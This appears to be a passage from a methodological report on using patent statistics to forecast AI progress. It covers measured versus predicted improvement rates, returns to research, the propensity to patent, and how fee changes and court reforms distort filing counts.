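| Source of rate | k | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
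|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted from patents up to 2020** | | | |
| Text generation | 1.96 | 7.1× | 4 months |
| Dialogue systems | 1.20 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Speech processing | 0.72 | 2.1× | 12 months |
| Computer vision | 0.47 | 1.6× | 18 months |
| **Measured or estimated for language models** | | | |
| Ho and colleagues, training, 2012–2023 | 1.04 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, running | 1.10 | 3× | 8 months |
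| Amodei's guess, 2025 | 1.39 | 4× | 6 months |
| MIRI, catching up, median | 2.77 | 16× | 3 months |
| MIRI, catching up, weighted average | 4.1 | 60× | 2 months |

The prediction for text generation is inside the measured range, but that range is so wide that almost any k between 1 and 4 would have given a prediction inside it. The comparison is also uneven, because many of the training technologies are measured by performance per dollar, which includes every source of improvement, whereas the first two measured rates leave out cheaper hardware. The cost of a given capability therefore falls faster than those two rates suggest, and the full rate would be closer to the prediction for text generation and further from the 0.50 to 0.65 for AI as a whole.

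The subfield ranking is the more interesting test. Based on patents granted by September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, text generation ranked first among AI applications, and language models did become the centre of the field. But the same method ranked deep learning below average among AI techniques, behind rule-based machine learning (0.92) and logic programming (0.73). Rezazadegan and colleagues called this perhaps their most striking result and suggested that deep learning could hit a bottleneck in computing power.

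Deep learning did not slow down as these patents suggested. It underlies every model in the lower half of the table. A forecaster who had moved money or probability from deep learning to logic programming because of these patents would have done badly. The researchers say they assessed deep learning's uses in language and vision separately, under those applications, but that split is itself a problem because most progress in text generation was progress in deep learning.

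One correct prediction and one bad miss aren't enough to judge the method, but forecasters should still use measured rates instead of predicted ones where they are available, as they now are for language models. For AI applications that nobody has measured well, the predicted rates may still be a rough guide to which are improving quickly and which slowly.

### Patents in idea production functions

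Economists also use patents in equations that relate research effort to technical progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate the most common one, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

A is the level of technology, for example how efficiently software uses computation, and I is the research effort. The left side is the growth rate of A. The exponent λ describes how much more progress comes from more effort at one time, and β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If A grows at a constant rate, the right side must also be constant, so β times the growth of A has to equal λ times the growth of I. The ratio of the exponents therefore equals the ratio of the two growth rates:

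$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

This ratio r is the returns to research. At r = 1.5, each doubling of research effort eventually produces one and a half doublings of A.

Patents can be used to measure either I or A, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in the law distort both uses. If patents measure the input, these changes make progress seem unresponsive to effort, so the estimate of λ comes out too low. The size of the error depends on whether the law's influence is irregular or steady.

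**Irregular errors.** Suppose the number of patents P follows research effort plus an unrelated error u, which comes from things like backlogs and rule changes:

$$\ln P = \ln I + u$$

An analyst who regresses progress on ln P, while the true relationship is with ln I, gets on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \lambda \times \frac{\text{Var}(\ln I)}{\text{Var}(\ln I) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

The variances here measure movements around the trend. If the error varies as much as research effort does, the fraction is one half, and a true λ of 0.6 appears as 0.3. With a β of 0.4, the estimated returns to research are then 0.75 instead of 1.5, if the analyst has β right. If the error is typically twice as large as the real movements, its variance is four times as large, and λ appears as 0.12. In this simple regression, random error in the patents always weakens the estimated effect of research, however many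 years of data the analyst has.

The full equation makes this worse because it also includes A, which tends to rise with research effort. Only the part of research effort that A does not explain helps to identify λ. If A explains three quarters of the variance in ln I, and the error variance is as large as the whole variance in ln I, the fraction falls from one half to 0.25/1.25, or one fifth. Noisy inputs are one likely reason why, as Erdil and colleagues report, in practice no measure of input may fit the data significantly better than assuming that research has no effect.

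An analyst can estimate the fraction in the formula by building two patent series with different methods, such as keywords and classification codes, removing the trend from both, and correlating them. The correlation equals the fraction if the two series' errors are unrelated and equally large. But the same law and backlog affect both series, so the real fraction is probably lower than the correlation.

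**Steady errors.** A subsidy that expands every year, or a growing habit of filing more applications per invention, adds a trend to the patent count. Averaging over more years does not remove it. The next table assumes that output grows 30% a year, research effort grows 20%, and these errors add ten percentage points to the patent count's annual growth.

| | Output growth | Input growth | Returns to research |
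|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Patents measure the input | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Patents measure the output | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |

The same ten points can thus make research look a third less productive or a third more productive, depending on where the analyst puts the patents. Ten points is a plausible assumption, because in the comparison by Hötte and colleagues, the choice of method for identifying AI patents alone shifted yearly growth by about that much. Adding a time trend to the regression could absorb the spurious growth, but it would also absorb most of the real signal, because research effort in AI has itself grown fairly steadily.

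### Why returns of 1 matter for automated research

In models of automated AI research, returns of 1 divide runaway growth from growth that fades. Suppose that AI systems do all of the research and the number of computers stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. With a constant c for that proportion, the equation becomes:

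$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β (r above 1), stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, every doubling takes equally long. In the table, a forecaster who used patents as the input would miss an acceleration that the true values imply, and one who used them as the output would expect a much sharper acceleration. The model leaves out physical limits and experiments that need more computers, so it describes a tendency rather than a prediction.

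Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) use a closely related condition in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. In their model, new ideas depend on research capital, such as computers, and on the existing stock of ideas. They rule out runaway growth by assuming that the exponents on these two add up to less than 1. If A stands for the stock of ideas and I for the capital in Jones's equation, their condition becomes (1 − β) + λ < 1, which is the same as r < 1. A forecaster who wants to know whether runaway growth will happen has to estimate r instead of assuming it is below 1.

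They did this without patents, using the measured performance and computing costs of 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and found that research with deep learning depends far more on capital than other American research does. Erdil and colleagues measured progress in chess software by how much less computation the program Stockfish needs to play at a given strength. Changes in patent law don't affect direct measures of output like these, though such measures have other problems. Patents are at most a fallback measure of the input, because researcher numbers, wages and spending on computing are usually closer to what the equation needs.

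### AI patents and capability over time

No published study seems to have tested whether a series of AI patents rises and falls with a direct measure of AI capability. Benson and Magee, Triulzi and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues all compare technologies with each other. Rezazadegan and colleagues came closest for AI but had no performance data. The claim that faster patenting signals faster AI progress is therefore an assumption.

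Analysts can now check a patent series against direct measures of AI capability. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people.

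These measures are available much sooner than patent data. Evaluators can test a model within days of its release, but an application first filed on the day of that GPT-6 Astra result would not be published until March 2028. Patents could give an early warning only if companies filed their inventions more than eighteen months before the resulting gains showed up in tests.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which summarises the work of Ho and colleagues, equates the transformer's introduction with almost two years of progress in the field, and a rule for dividing computation between a model's size and its training data with 8 to 16 months. Together they make up roughly a quarter of the progress from 2012 to 2023, although Epoch AI cautions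 that its method can't reliably estimate the effect of single innovations. In a count of patent families, the transformer adds only one, and the rule might add none because it is an empirical finding.

The same analysis found that better algorithms contributed about half as much as more computation. Even a perfect count of algorithmic inventions would therefore cover only about a third of the improvement in language models. Chip patents cover part of the rest, but much of the extra computation came from spending more money on existing hardware. The laboratories behind the leading models also hold few patents, and companies openly release important software such as Meta's Llama models.

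An analyst could run the missing test with the USPTO's AI patent dataset and the efficiency data of Ho and colleagues. The 2023 edition of the dataset is nearly complete for first filings up to about mid-2022, so the two sources overlap for ten full years, 2012 to 2021. With ten yearly values, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could detect only a strong link. Trying several lags makes a false finding more likely. If five lags were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

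Comparing fields within AI would give the test more data. Pairolero and colleagues label each component of their dataset separately, and researchers have years of benchmark results for several of these, such as vision and speech. If patenting in one component sped up before its performance did, and the others showed no such change, that would be much stronger evidence that patents are a leading indicator than any total could provide. The analyst would have to choose the lag in advance and date the patents by first filing.

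## Estimate how much of invention gets patented

A patent series can follow progress in AI only if companies patent a fairly steady share of what they invent and file a fairly steady number of applications on each invention. The accounting identity combines both habits in one term, a, the number of applications per invention. It helps to split that term in two:

$$a = p \times m$$

Here p is the share of inventions on which a company files at least one application, and m is the number of applications per patented invention. Economists who write about the propensity to patent often mean p alone, but p and a can move in opposite directions. A company that patents 36% of its inventions and files three applications on each has an a of 1.08. If it then patents only 30% but files four applications on each, a rises to 1.20. A survey that measured p would show a fall in patenting, although the company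 would file 11% more applications for the same number of inventions.

### Surveys of companies and lists of inventions

Most estimates of p come from surveys. Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturers in the early 1980s what percentage of their patentable inventions they had patented. In the early 1990s, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories, and Arundel and Kabla surveyed 604 of Europe's largest industrial firms. Other researchers start with a list of inventions and look for the matching patents. Fontana and colleagues did this for about 2,800 inventions that won an award from the magazine *R&D* between 1977 and 2004, and Taalbi (2025), in *Innovation with and without patents*, did it for 4,460 Swedish innovations from 1970 to 2015. All the figures below except the Swedish one come from a literature review by de Rassenfosse (2025), *What Proportion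 of Knowledge is Patented?*

| Study | Inventions covered | Share patented |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Patentable inventions of US manufacturers | 50% (primary metals) to 86% (machinery) |
| Cohen, Nelson and Walsh | Innovations of US manufacturing laboratories | 49% of products, 31% of processes |
| Arundel and Kabla | Innovations of large European firms | 36% of products, 25% of processes |
| Fontana and colleagues | Award-winning new products | 10% |
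| Taalbi | Swedish innovations | 44% |

The estimates run from 10% to 86%, and much of the spread probably comes from what each study counts as an invention. Mansfield left out inventions that companies could not have patented, which raises the share patented. Fontana and colleagues did not rely on managers' memories, but their method can miss a patent that covers only one component or that a supplier owns, so 10% may be too low.

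In all three surveys, companies patented products more often than processes. A competitor can buy a product and take it apart, so secrecy protects it poorly. A process can be kept secret inside the factory, and patenting it would mean describing it well enough for a skilled person to copy. Patenting rates also vary by industry. Arundel and Kabla found that European drug companies patented close to 80% of their new products, more than twice the average for all industries. The surveys covered manufacturers or industrial firms, so none gives a figure for software.

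*Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) uses a newer US Census Bureau survey that does include software companies and sampled over 40,000 businesses a year. The paper combines survey answers from 2008 to 2015 with records of granted patents. Only 1.4% of American firms with five or more employees obtained patents, but those firms did 87% of private research. The share of inventions patented could be much lower than 87%, because a firm with one patent and a hundred secret inventions still counts as a patenting firm. With research this concentrated, a few large companies largely determine the patent total, so a change in patenting policy at some of them can move a national series.

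A quarter of firms that did research obtained patents. Hall, Helmers and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of such firms in the United Kingdom applied for a patent, but they defined research broadly, which probably explains part of the difference.

The Census Bureau asked firms how important each kind of protection was to them, not what share of their inventions they patented. In information technology, 15% of firms rated patents as somewhat or very important, and 38% rated trade secrets that way. In the life sciences, the figures were 53% for patents and 63% for trade secrets. The information technology group is only a rough match for AI, because it combines software publishers with chip makers, engineering firms and management consultants. A laboratory that sold only research would fall in the life science group, which includes the industry code for research services.

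Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that firms that value one kind of protection tend to value the others too. An AI company's emphasis on secrecy is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped patenting.

Taalbi's Swedish data cover 45 years, long enough for the mix of industries to change. An earlier version, *Innovation with and without patents* (2022), splits each decade's change in p into changes within industries, changes in the mix, and an interaction between the two. With $w_j$ as the share of inventions that come from industry j, the formula is:

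$$\Delta p = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta p_j + \sum_j p_j\,\Delta w_j + \sum_j \Delta w_j\,\Delta p_j$$

Suppose that chip companies patent 60% of their inventions and model developers patent 20%, and that each group produces half of all AI inventions. The overall share of inventions patented, p, is 40%. If model developers come to produce 80% of the inventions, p falls to 28% even though no company has changed its policy. A forecaster who uses a single p for all of AI would miss this change, so it is better to estimate p separately for each group.

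Taalbi also estimates that patents contain about 15% of the information about which innovations took place. This is well below the 44% of innovations that have a patent, because measures of patent quality identify only a small fraction of those patents.

### Selection inside one company

*Lifting the veil* (Criscuolo, Alexy and colleagues, 2018) examines how companies choose what to patent, which surveys and lists don't show. It uses about 40,000 invention disclosures (internal reports of inventions) from one multinational company in information and communication technology, covering about twenty years up to 2010. The company required employees to file a disclosure for every invention.

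A patent specialist searched for earlier inventions for each disclosure and made a recommendation to one of twelve boards. The boards judged almost half of the disclosures not to be new or inventive and gave up the company's rights to them. They shelved almost 10% as inventive but not currently useful, and kept fewer than 1% secret. The company filed applications on the rest, roughly 40%, and later patented 15% of the shelved ideas.

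From these figures, p is about 42% of all disclosures, or about four-fifths of the ideas the company considered inventive. The company therefore falls at the low or high end of the surveys, depending on the denominator. Neither figure includes ideas that employees never wrote up.

The choice also depended on matters unrelated to the inventions. Each board had a yearly budget that went first to renewal fees for existing patents, and some boards said they did not file because they lacked money. Criscuolo and colleagues estimate that doubling a specialist's workload would lower an idea's chance of a patent filing from 50% to about 44%. Evaluating the idea near the end of the financial year would lower it from 50% to about 48%, although that effect is only borderline significant.

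These accidents of timing and workload help researchers because they affect filing but presumably not the quality of the ideas. Criscuolo and colleagues used them in the economist James Heckman's two-step method. The first equation predicts which disclosures become patents, using workload, the specialist's diligence and the time of year. The second estimates the relationship being studied, allowing for the ideas the company did not patent.

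They applied the method to an earlier finding that inventors with more past patents are more likely to patent again. Using patents alone, they estimated that the least successful inventors were 48.7% less likely to patent than the most successful. The correction reduced this gap to 22.1%, but it hardly changed a second finding, that successful inventors explore fewer new technical areas. Because selection can more than double one estimate and barely affect another, even within a single company, this study's correction can't be used as a general discount.

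### The patent equation

Companies seldom open their disclosure files, so most researchers compare patents with research spending instead. Let R be an industry's research spending, φ its research productivity and γ the percentage by which inventions rise when spending rises by 1%. The number of inventions is then $I = \phi R^{\gamma}$, and patent applications are $P = aI$. In logarithms, for industry i in year t:

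$$\ln P_{it} = \ln a_{it} + \ln \phi_{it} + \gamma \ln R_{it}$$

Researchers observe only P and R. They replace the two unknown terms with an industry effect α, a year effect τ and a random error ε:

$$\ln P_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \gamma \ln R_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The industry effect absorbs lasting differences between industries, such as drug companies' practice of patenting most of their products. The year effect absorbs whatever raises or lowers patents in all industries at once. A year effect that rises by 0.10 could mean that companies filed 10% more applications per invention, that researchers produced 10% more inventions per dollar, or some mixture of the two. Adding more years or industries to the data doesn't separate these explanations, because a and φ enter the equation in the same way. If P counts grants instead of applications, the year effect also includes the share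 of applications that the patent office allows and how quickly it processes them.

The estimate of γ has a similar problem. If companies file more applications per invention as their budgets grow, so that a rises by 0.2% for every 1% increase in R, the regression gives γ + 0.2 instead of γ. This is plausible because Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that larger firms care much more about patents. An error in γ also affects the year effects. After the mid-1980s, patenting in the United States grew by around 5% a year, and real research spending grew by about 2.4% a year in the late 1980s. To make up the difference, the year effects must have risen by about 2.6% a year if γ is 1, or 3.8% if γ is 0.5.

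Frederic Scherer estimated γ in 1983 by matching the patents of several hundred large American companies to their research spending in each line of business. Patents rose roughly in proportion to spending in most industries, which suggests a γ near 1, but the number of patents per dollar varied widely between industries. Data from a single period like this can rank industries by patents per dollar but cannot show year effects.

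Zvi Griliches noted in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990) that the number of American patents per research dollar had been falling for a long time. This could mean that φ had fallen, so that each dollar bought less invention, or that the meaning of a patent had changed, as Griliches concluded. Both explanations fit the same numbers, so the patent equation alone can't show which is right.

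Griliches (1989) attributed almost all of the fall in American patent grants during the 1970s to the Patent Office itself, so treating grants as a count of inventions would wrongly suggest that American technology declined. Grants were lowest in 1979, when the office lacked the money to print patents it had approved. According to a study that Griliches cites, for some time after 1968 the office also issued a fixed number of patents each week and changed that number only occasionally as the backlog varied. In the accounting identity, these year effects are changes in W, the office's pace. Dating each granted patent by its application removes most of the problem, since a patent that the office prints late still counts in the year the company filed it.

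### The court reform of 1982 and the surge in patenting

The most studied attempt to separate a from φ concerns the surge in American patenting during the 1980s. In 1982, Congress moved patent appeals from the regional appeals courts to a single new court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which made patents more likely to survive a legal challenge. In 1985 and 1986, Texas Instruments won infringement suits against Japanese chip makers, and Polaroid won a case that forced Kodak out of the instant-camera business and eventually cost Kodak almost a billion dollars.

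Hall (2004), in *Exploring the Patent Explosion*, tested when growth in patenting changed. Successful patent applications, counted by filing date, grew by an average of about 0.3% a year before 1984 and almost 7% a year afterwards. A statistical test that did not fix the year of the break in advance also gave 1984. This timing fits the court reform, but it would fit any other change in American research in those years equally well. The economist Adam Jaffe called the overlap between legal change and the surge in patents a major challenge for researchers.

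Kortum and Lerner (1997), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, addressed the problem by looking at where inventors came from and where they filed. If a friendlier court had made American patents more valuable, inventors from every country should have filed more in the United States. If American companies had become more inventive, they should have filed more both at home and abroad. A simple version of the method is:

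$$\ln P_{cd,t} = S_{c,t} + D_{d,t} + F_{cd}$$

P is the number of applications that inventors from country c file in country d. The source effect S measures changes that affect a country's inventors wherever they file, and the destination effect D measures changes that affect everyone who files in a country. F is a constant for each pair of countries, included because inventors always file most at home.

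The invented numbers in this table show why both directions of foreign filing matter.

| Applications | Before | After a friendlier US court | After a rise in US invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Americans in the US | 60,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| By Americans abroad | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| By foreigners in the US | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| By foreigners abroad | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

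Domestic filings by Americans rise by half in both cases, so an analyst could not use that series alone to distinguish the explanations. The other American row and the filings by foreigners in the United States differ between the two cases.

The actual data looked like the last column. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution* (1998), the United States did not become a more popular place to file relative to other countries. The biggest jump was in filings by American inventors, both at home and abroad. Hall's figures are consistent with this. After 1984, the yearly growth rate of patents with American inventors rose by about eight percentage points, while that of American patents with Asian inventors did not change.

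Kortum and Lerner also found that the increase spanned many technologies and included small and new patentees. They concluded that companies had become better at managing research, partly by shifting towards more applied work that yields more patentable discoveries.

Their method can count the effects of a legal change as invention, because the source effect includes everything that changes for a country's inventors. Suppose that the new court and the Kodak judgment led American companies to hire patent lawyers and file on more of their inventions. Filing abroad costs less once a company has prepared an American application, so the companies' foreign filings would rise too, and the method would count that rise as invention. The test therefore rules out the possibility that the court only made America a better place to file, but the court may still have increased patenting by changing the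 habits of American companies.

Hall found evidence for a change in patenting habits by sorting patents first by technology and then by the industry of the company that owned them. Patenting by American inventors had grown across a broad range of technologies, as Kortum and Lerner had found. But the surge occurred only among electrical, computing and instrument firms, which had increased their patenting in every technology. Hall read this as a shift in the strategy of one sector, since a general rise in inventiveness should have raised patenting by chemical and mechanical firms as well. The industry data covered only publicly traded firms, and Hall called for further tests.

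Hall also summarises a study of semiconductor firms conducted with Rosemarie Ziedonis. Patents per research dollar in that industry doubled over ten years, and the two researchers asked patent lawyers and chief executives why. A chip can depend on patents held by many companies, and the managers feared that a rival could get a court order to shut down a factory. Their companies built large patent portfolios to bargain with, even though surveys show that the industry does not rely on patents to profit from its inventions.

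This is stronger evidence for propensity than Hall's sorting of patents, because it includes the reasons managers gave. A doubling over ten years is growth of about 7% a year. If propensity accounts for all of that growth, it rose about 7% a year in this one industry. If research also became more productive, propensity rose more slowly.

Later work hasn't settled the question for the economy as a whole. Cook (2007), in *On Understanding the Increase in U.S. Patent Litigation*, tested both explanations on the growth of patent lawsuits and found that court outcomes and research productivity both contributed. A mixture seems the most likely explanation for patenting too. Kortum and Lerner give good reason to doubt that foreigners were responding to the court, but the semiconductor study is good evidence that some American companies were.

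### Data that separate propensity from productivity

To split the year effects, an analyst needs data from outside the patent equation. The analyst can calculate m, the number of applications per patented invention, from patent records by dividing the number of applications by the number of patent families, as long as every application is counted. Estimating p, the share of inventions that are patented, requires other sources, such as repeated surveys or lists of inventions like Taalbi's.

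As an invented example, suppose that patents per research dollar double in ten years and that γ is 1. Surveys show p rising from 30% to 45%, and family data show m rising from 1.5 to 1.8. The growth in the year effects then splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{\ln 2}_{0.69} = \underbrace{\ln \tfrac{45}{30}}_{0.41} + \underbrace{\ln \tfrac{1.8}{1.5}}_{0.18} + \underbrace{\Delta \ln \phi}_{0.10}$$

Only about a seventh of the apparent gain is research productivity. This estimate is sensitive to survey error. If p had actually risen from 30% to 40%, productivity would have contributed 0.22 instead of 0.10.

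When no survey exists, an analyst can look for something that changes the propensity to patent but has little immediate effect on invention. In the company that Criscuolo and colleagues studied, this was the patent specialists' workload. For a whole country, it can be a sudden fee change.

In a 2009 study of 34 countries, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Bruno van Pottelsberghe related the number of patents per unit of research to policies that should affect research productivity, such as education and science policy, and to features of the patent system that should affect filing. Both mattered, so a country with more patents per researcher is not necessarily better at research. Separating the two effects requires assuming that each policy affects only one of them, but strong patent rights, for example, could encourage research as well as filing.

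AI research output can also be measured directly, as Besiroglu and colleagues did by using computer vision results instead of patents. If patents per research dollar rise while measured progress per research dollar stays flat, the rise is more likely to come from a greater propensity to patent than from more invention. The comparison can't separate the two exactly, because a few important inventions can produce most of the measured progress while thousands of minor ones account for most of the patents.

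### Which estimates carry over to AI

The survey percentages don't carry over to AI. They describe manufacturers, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and even for the same kind of company they vary with the definition of an invention. Dividing the number of AI patents by 0.36 therefore gives an unfounded estimate of the number of AI inventions.

The gap between products and processes probably carries over to AI. A training method resembles a manufacturing process, since it stays on the developer's computers and outsiders can rarely tell who is using it. AI features that customers can see are closer to products. Patent counts therefore probably cover training methods less well than applications, although training methods account for much of the progress in language models. AI also differs from older industries in that its researchers often publish their methods or release them openly, and the surveys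 offer little help in judging how that affects p.

The semiconductor result is a reasonable guide to how fast the propensity to patent can drift in AI. As with chips, one AI product can depend on inventions with many different owners, which gives companies a reason to build portfolios for bargaining. A 7% yearly rise in that propensity would explain about a quarter of the average 29% yearly growth in the AI Index's patent grants from 2010 to 2024. An adjustment of 7% a year is plausible, but subsidies or a rush to file can raise a count faster than that for a few years.

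The relationship between patents and research spending transfers much less well to AI, because AI research is more capital-intensive. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a competitive firm using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering, with most of that capital in computers. Suppose that computing rises from 10% to 40% of a laboratory's budget, while its spending on staff and its number of patents stay the same. Its budget grows by half, and its patents per dollar fall by a third. The patent equation would show a fall in propensity or productivity, even though the laboratory had only bought more computers. For AI, patents per researcher is a safer ratio, or the equation can include computing and staff as separate inputs.

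Company size is another reason to expect drift. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that larger firms value patents more, but that older firms don't value them more than younger firms of the same size do. AI laboratories have grown very quickly, so their filings may rise faster than their inventions. Because the survey compared different firms at one time and did not follow them as they grew, it supports checking the largest filers separately but not applying a correction.

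Kortum and Lerner's method does carry over, because it uses only patent records and needs no assumption about how much companies spend. It suits China well, because subsidies there encourage filing at home. Such subsidies mostly add applications by Chinese inventors in China and have little effect on their filings abroad or on foreigners' filings in China. A rise in invention, by contrast, should also raise Chinese filings abroad. Those filings can appear late, because applicants can wait up to about thirty months before they choose foreign countries. At the end of 2026, allowing some months for publication, foreign filings are reasonably complete only for inventions first filed by about the end of 2023.

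## Correct filing counts for fees, subsidies and deadlines

Company strategy usually changes the propensity to patent over several years. Governments can change it much faster by raising a fee, paying people to apply, or announcing a start date for new rules. These faster changes are easier to correct for because official documents give their dates and often the size of the fee or subsidy.

### How strongly filings respond to fees

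The price elasticity of filing is the percentage change in applications that follows a 1% rise in fees. With Q for applications and F for the fee:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta \ln Q}{\Delta \ln F}$$

When the elasticity is between 0 and −1, a fee rise reduces applications but increases the office's revenue. In a USPTO example with an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% fee rise leads to 5% fewer applications and 4.5% more revenue.

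De Rassenfosse and Van Pottelsberghe (2012) estimated the price elasticity of demand for patents at about −0.30, using fees and filings at the European, American and Japanese offices since 1980. They concluded that low European fees, which fell steeply in the 1990s, contributed significantly to the rising propensity to patent in Europe. The estimate is somewhat sensitive to method. An earlier version, van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie and de Rassenfosse's *On the price elasticity of demand for patents*, put it at about −0.4, similar to the elasticity of household demand for oil or water.

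At −0.3, a 10% fee rise cuts filings by about 3%:

$$1.10^{-0.3} = 0.972$$

To correct for the fee rise, a forecaster divides later counts by 0.972. If an office received 10,000 AI applications in the year before the rise and 9,900 in the year after, the corrected second figure is about 10,190, so an apparent fall of 1% becomes growth of 1.9%. With an elasticity of −0.5, the same method gives growth of 3.8%. The adjustment for an ordinary fee change is therefore small compared with the growth of AI patenting, which has often been above 20% a year.

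These estimates do not necessarily conflict with a USPTO-commissioned study, which found that the American fee structure does not affect decisions about patenting. That structure defers about half of the cost of examination to later maintenance fees, so the finding is about when applicants pay. Applicants could be indifferent to the timing and still file less when the total goes up.

### The American fee rise of 1982

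The largest fee increase in USPTO history took effect on October 1, 1982. Official fees between filing and grant rose from about $239 to $800, and new renewal fees brought the cost of keeping a patent for its full term to $3,200. *Are Patent Fees Effective at Weeding out Low-quality Patents?* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2014) uses this increase to study which patents a higher fee removes. Congress raised fees because the office was short of money, not because of worries about patent quality, so the increase is a fairly clean experiment.

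Applications fell from 116,052 in 1982 to 96,847 in 1983 and recovered only to 109,010 in 1984, although industrial research spending grew by about 9% a year. Fees rose 3.35-fold, so the formula above predicts a 30% drop, since $3.35^{-0.3}$ is 0.70. If applications had otherwise kept pace with research spending, they would have reached about 137,000 in 1984, so the actual shortfall was 21%, which implies an elasticity of about −0.2. The true response was probably weaker, because a rush to file before the deadline had inflated the 1982 figure.

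The elasticity also depends on whether the price includes attorney costs. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe estimate that a patent attorney cost about $440 at the time. With that included, the cost of an application rose only 1.8-fold, so the same shortfall implies an elasticity of about −0.4. Forecasters can apply an elasticity only to the kind of price used to estimate it, which for the −0.30 is official fees alone.

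To find out which patents disappeared, the researchers compared American applicants with foreign companies that were extending existing patents to the United States. The foreign companies already paid for an application at home and often for a translation, so the new fee raised their total cost by a smaller percentage. The researchers then estimated each patent's quality, meaning the size of the technical step, and its private value, neither of which they could observe directly. They inferred quality from later citations and the number of independent claims. They inferred private value from the same measures, the number of countries in which the owner sought protection, and how often the owner renewed the patent.

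The fee rise removed about 14% of the patents in the lowest tenth by quality. It had no clear effect when the cutoff was the lowest fifth, so the screening was confined to the very bottom. The effect was strongest among companies with more than 20 patents. The published version, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2018), lowered the 14% estimate to about 10%.

Even so, most of the missing applications were probably not junk. Suppose that a company files 100 applications before a fee rise and 94 after it, and that the share in the lowest-quality group falls from 10% to 8.8%, as it did for the American applicants. The company then files 1.7 fewer of the worst applications, a drop of 17%, and 4.3 fewer of the others, a drop of about 5%. A fee rise therefore lowers the count by a larger percentage than it lowers the amount of good invention, but a forecaster can't treat the whole drop as harmless.

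### The American fees of January 2025

The current American patent fees, set by USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), took effect on January 19, 2025. Most fees rose by about 7.5%, and the combined fees for filing, search and examination rose by 10%, from $1,820 to $2,000 for a large company. That is still far below the $6,165 the office spent on these steps for an average application in 2023. The new schedule also charges for long lists of cited documents, which matters more for citation metrics than for filing counts.

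The bigger change was a charge on late continuations and similar follow-up applications. An applicant pays an extra $2,700 if the new application is filed more than six years after the earliest American filing date it relies on, or $4,000 if more than nine years after. Small companies pay 40% of these amounts and the smallest applicants 20%. The office added the charge because it examines applications at a loss and recovers the money from maintenance fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after grant, and a patent granted late in its twenty-year term expires before some of those fees fall due.

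The USPTO expected the charge to affect 19.7% of such follow-up applications, or about 6.5% of all applications. The next table applies the elasticity of −0.3 to each group.

| Application by a large company | Share of filings | Fee before | Fee after | Predicted change in filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inventions and follow-ups within six years | 93.5% | $1,820 | $2,000 | −2.8% |
| Follow-ups after six to nine years | 3.8% | $1,820 | $4,700 | −25% |
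| Follow-ups after more than nine years | 2.7% | $1,820 | $6,000 | −30% |

Together these imply 4.4% fewer applications, with late follow-ups accounting for about two-fifths of the drop. The predicted drop in late follow-ups is probably too large. The experience of 1982 suggests that applicants respond less than proportionally to very large fee rises, and an applicant can avoid the new charge by filing sooner instead of not filing at all. In *USPTO fee increases set for January 19, 2025*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright recommended both this and filing before the deadline. Counting patent families removes most of the distortion from late follow-ups.

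Total applications have not fallen so far. They rose 2% in fiscal year 2025, to roughly 475,000, and USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026) forecasts 494,000 for 2027, 2.0% above its projection for 2026. Either filings would have grown faster at the old fees, or the elasticity is now closer to zero. We can't tell which from two yearly totals, especially since fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024 and so includes months under both fee schedules.

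American consumer prices rose by about 22% between the previous fee change, in October 2020, and January 2025, so even after the 10% rise that month, filing fees were about 10% lower in real terms than in late 2020. With a fee elasticity of −0.3, that fall alone would have made filings about 3% higher than in 2020. The 10% rise is still the right figure for studying the months around January 2025, because applicants faced that jump when the new fees took effect. The change in real fees is the right one for comparing 2020 with 2025.

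Another general change in American fees is unlikely soon. In the *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026), a former director of the office said that the full process takes about two years and that the office had used its power to set fees seven times in fifteen years. That power was due to lapse in September 2026. Congress extended it to December 12, 2026, according to *Ranking Member Johnson’s Opening Statement At Hearing On Protecting America’s Patent System* (2026). If it lapses, existing fees stay in force and inflation slowly reduces their real value. With prices rising 3% a year, that would add a little under 1% a year to filings.

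### China's subsidies

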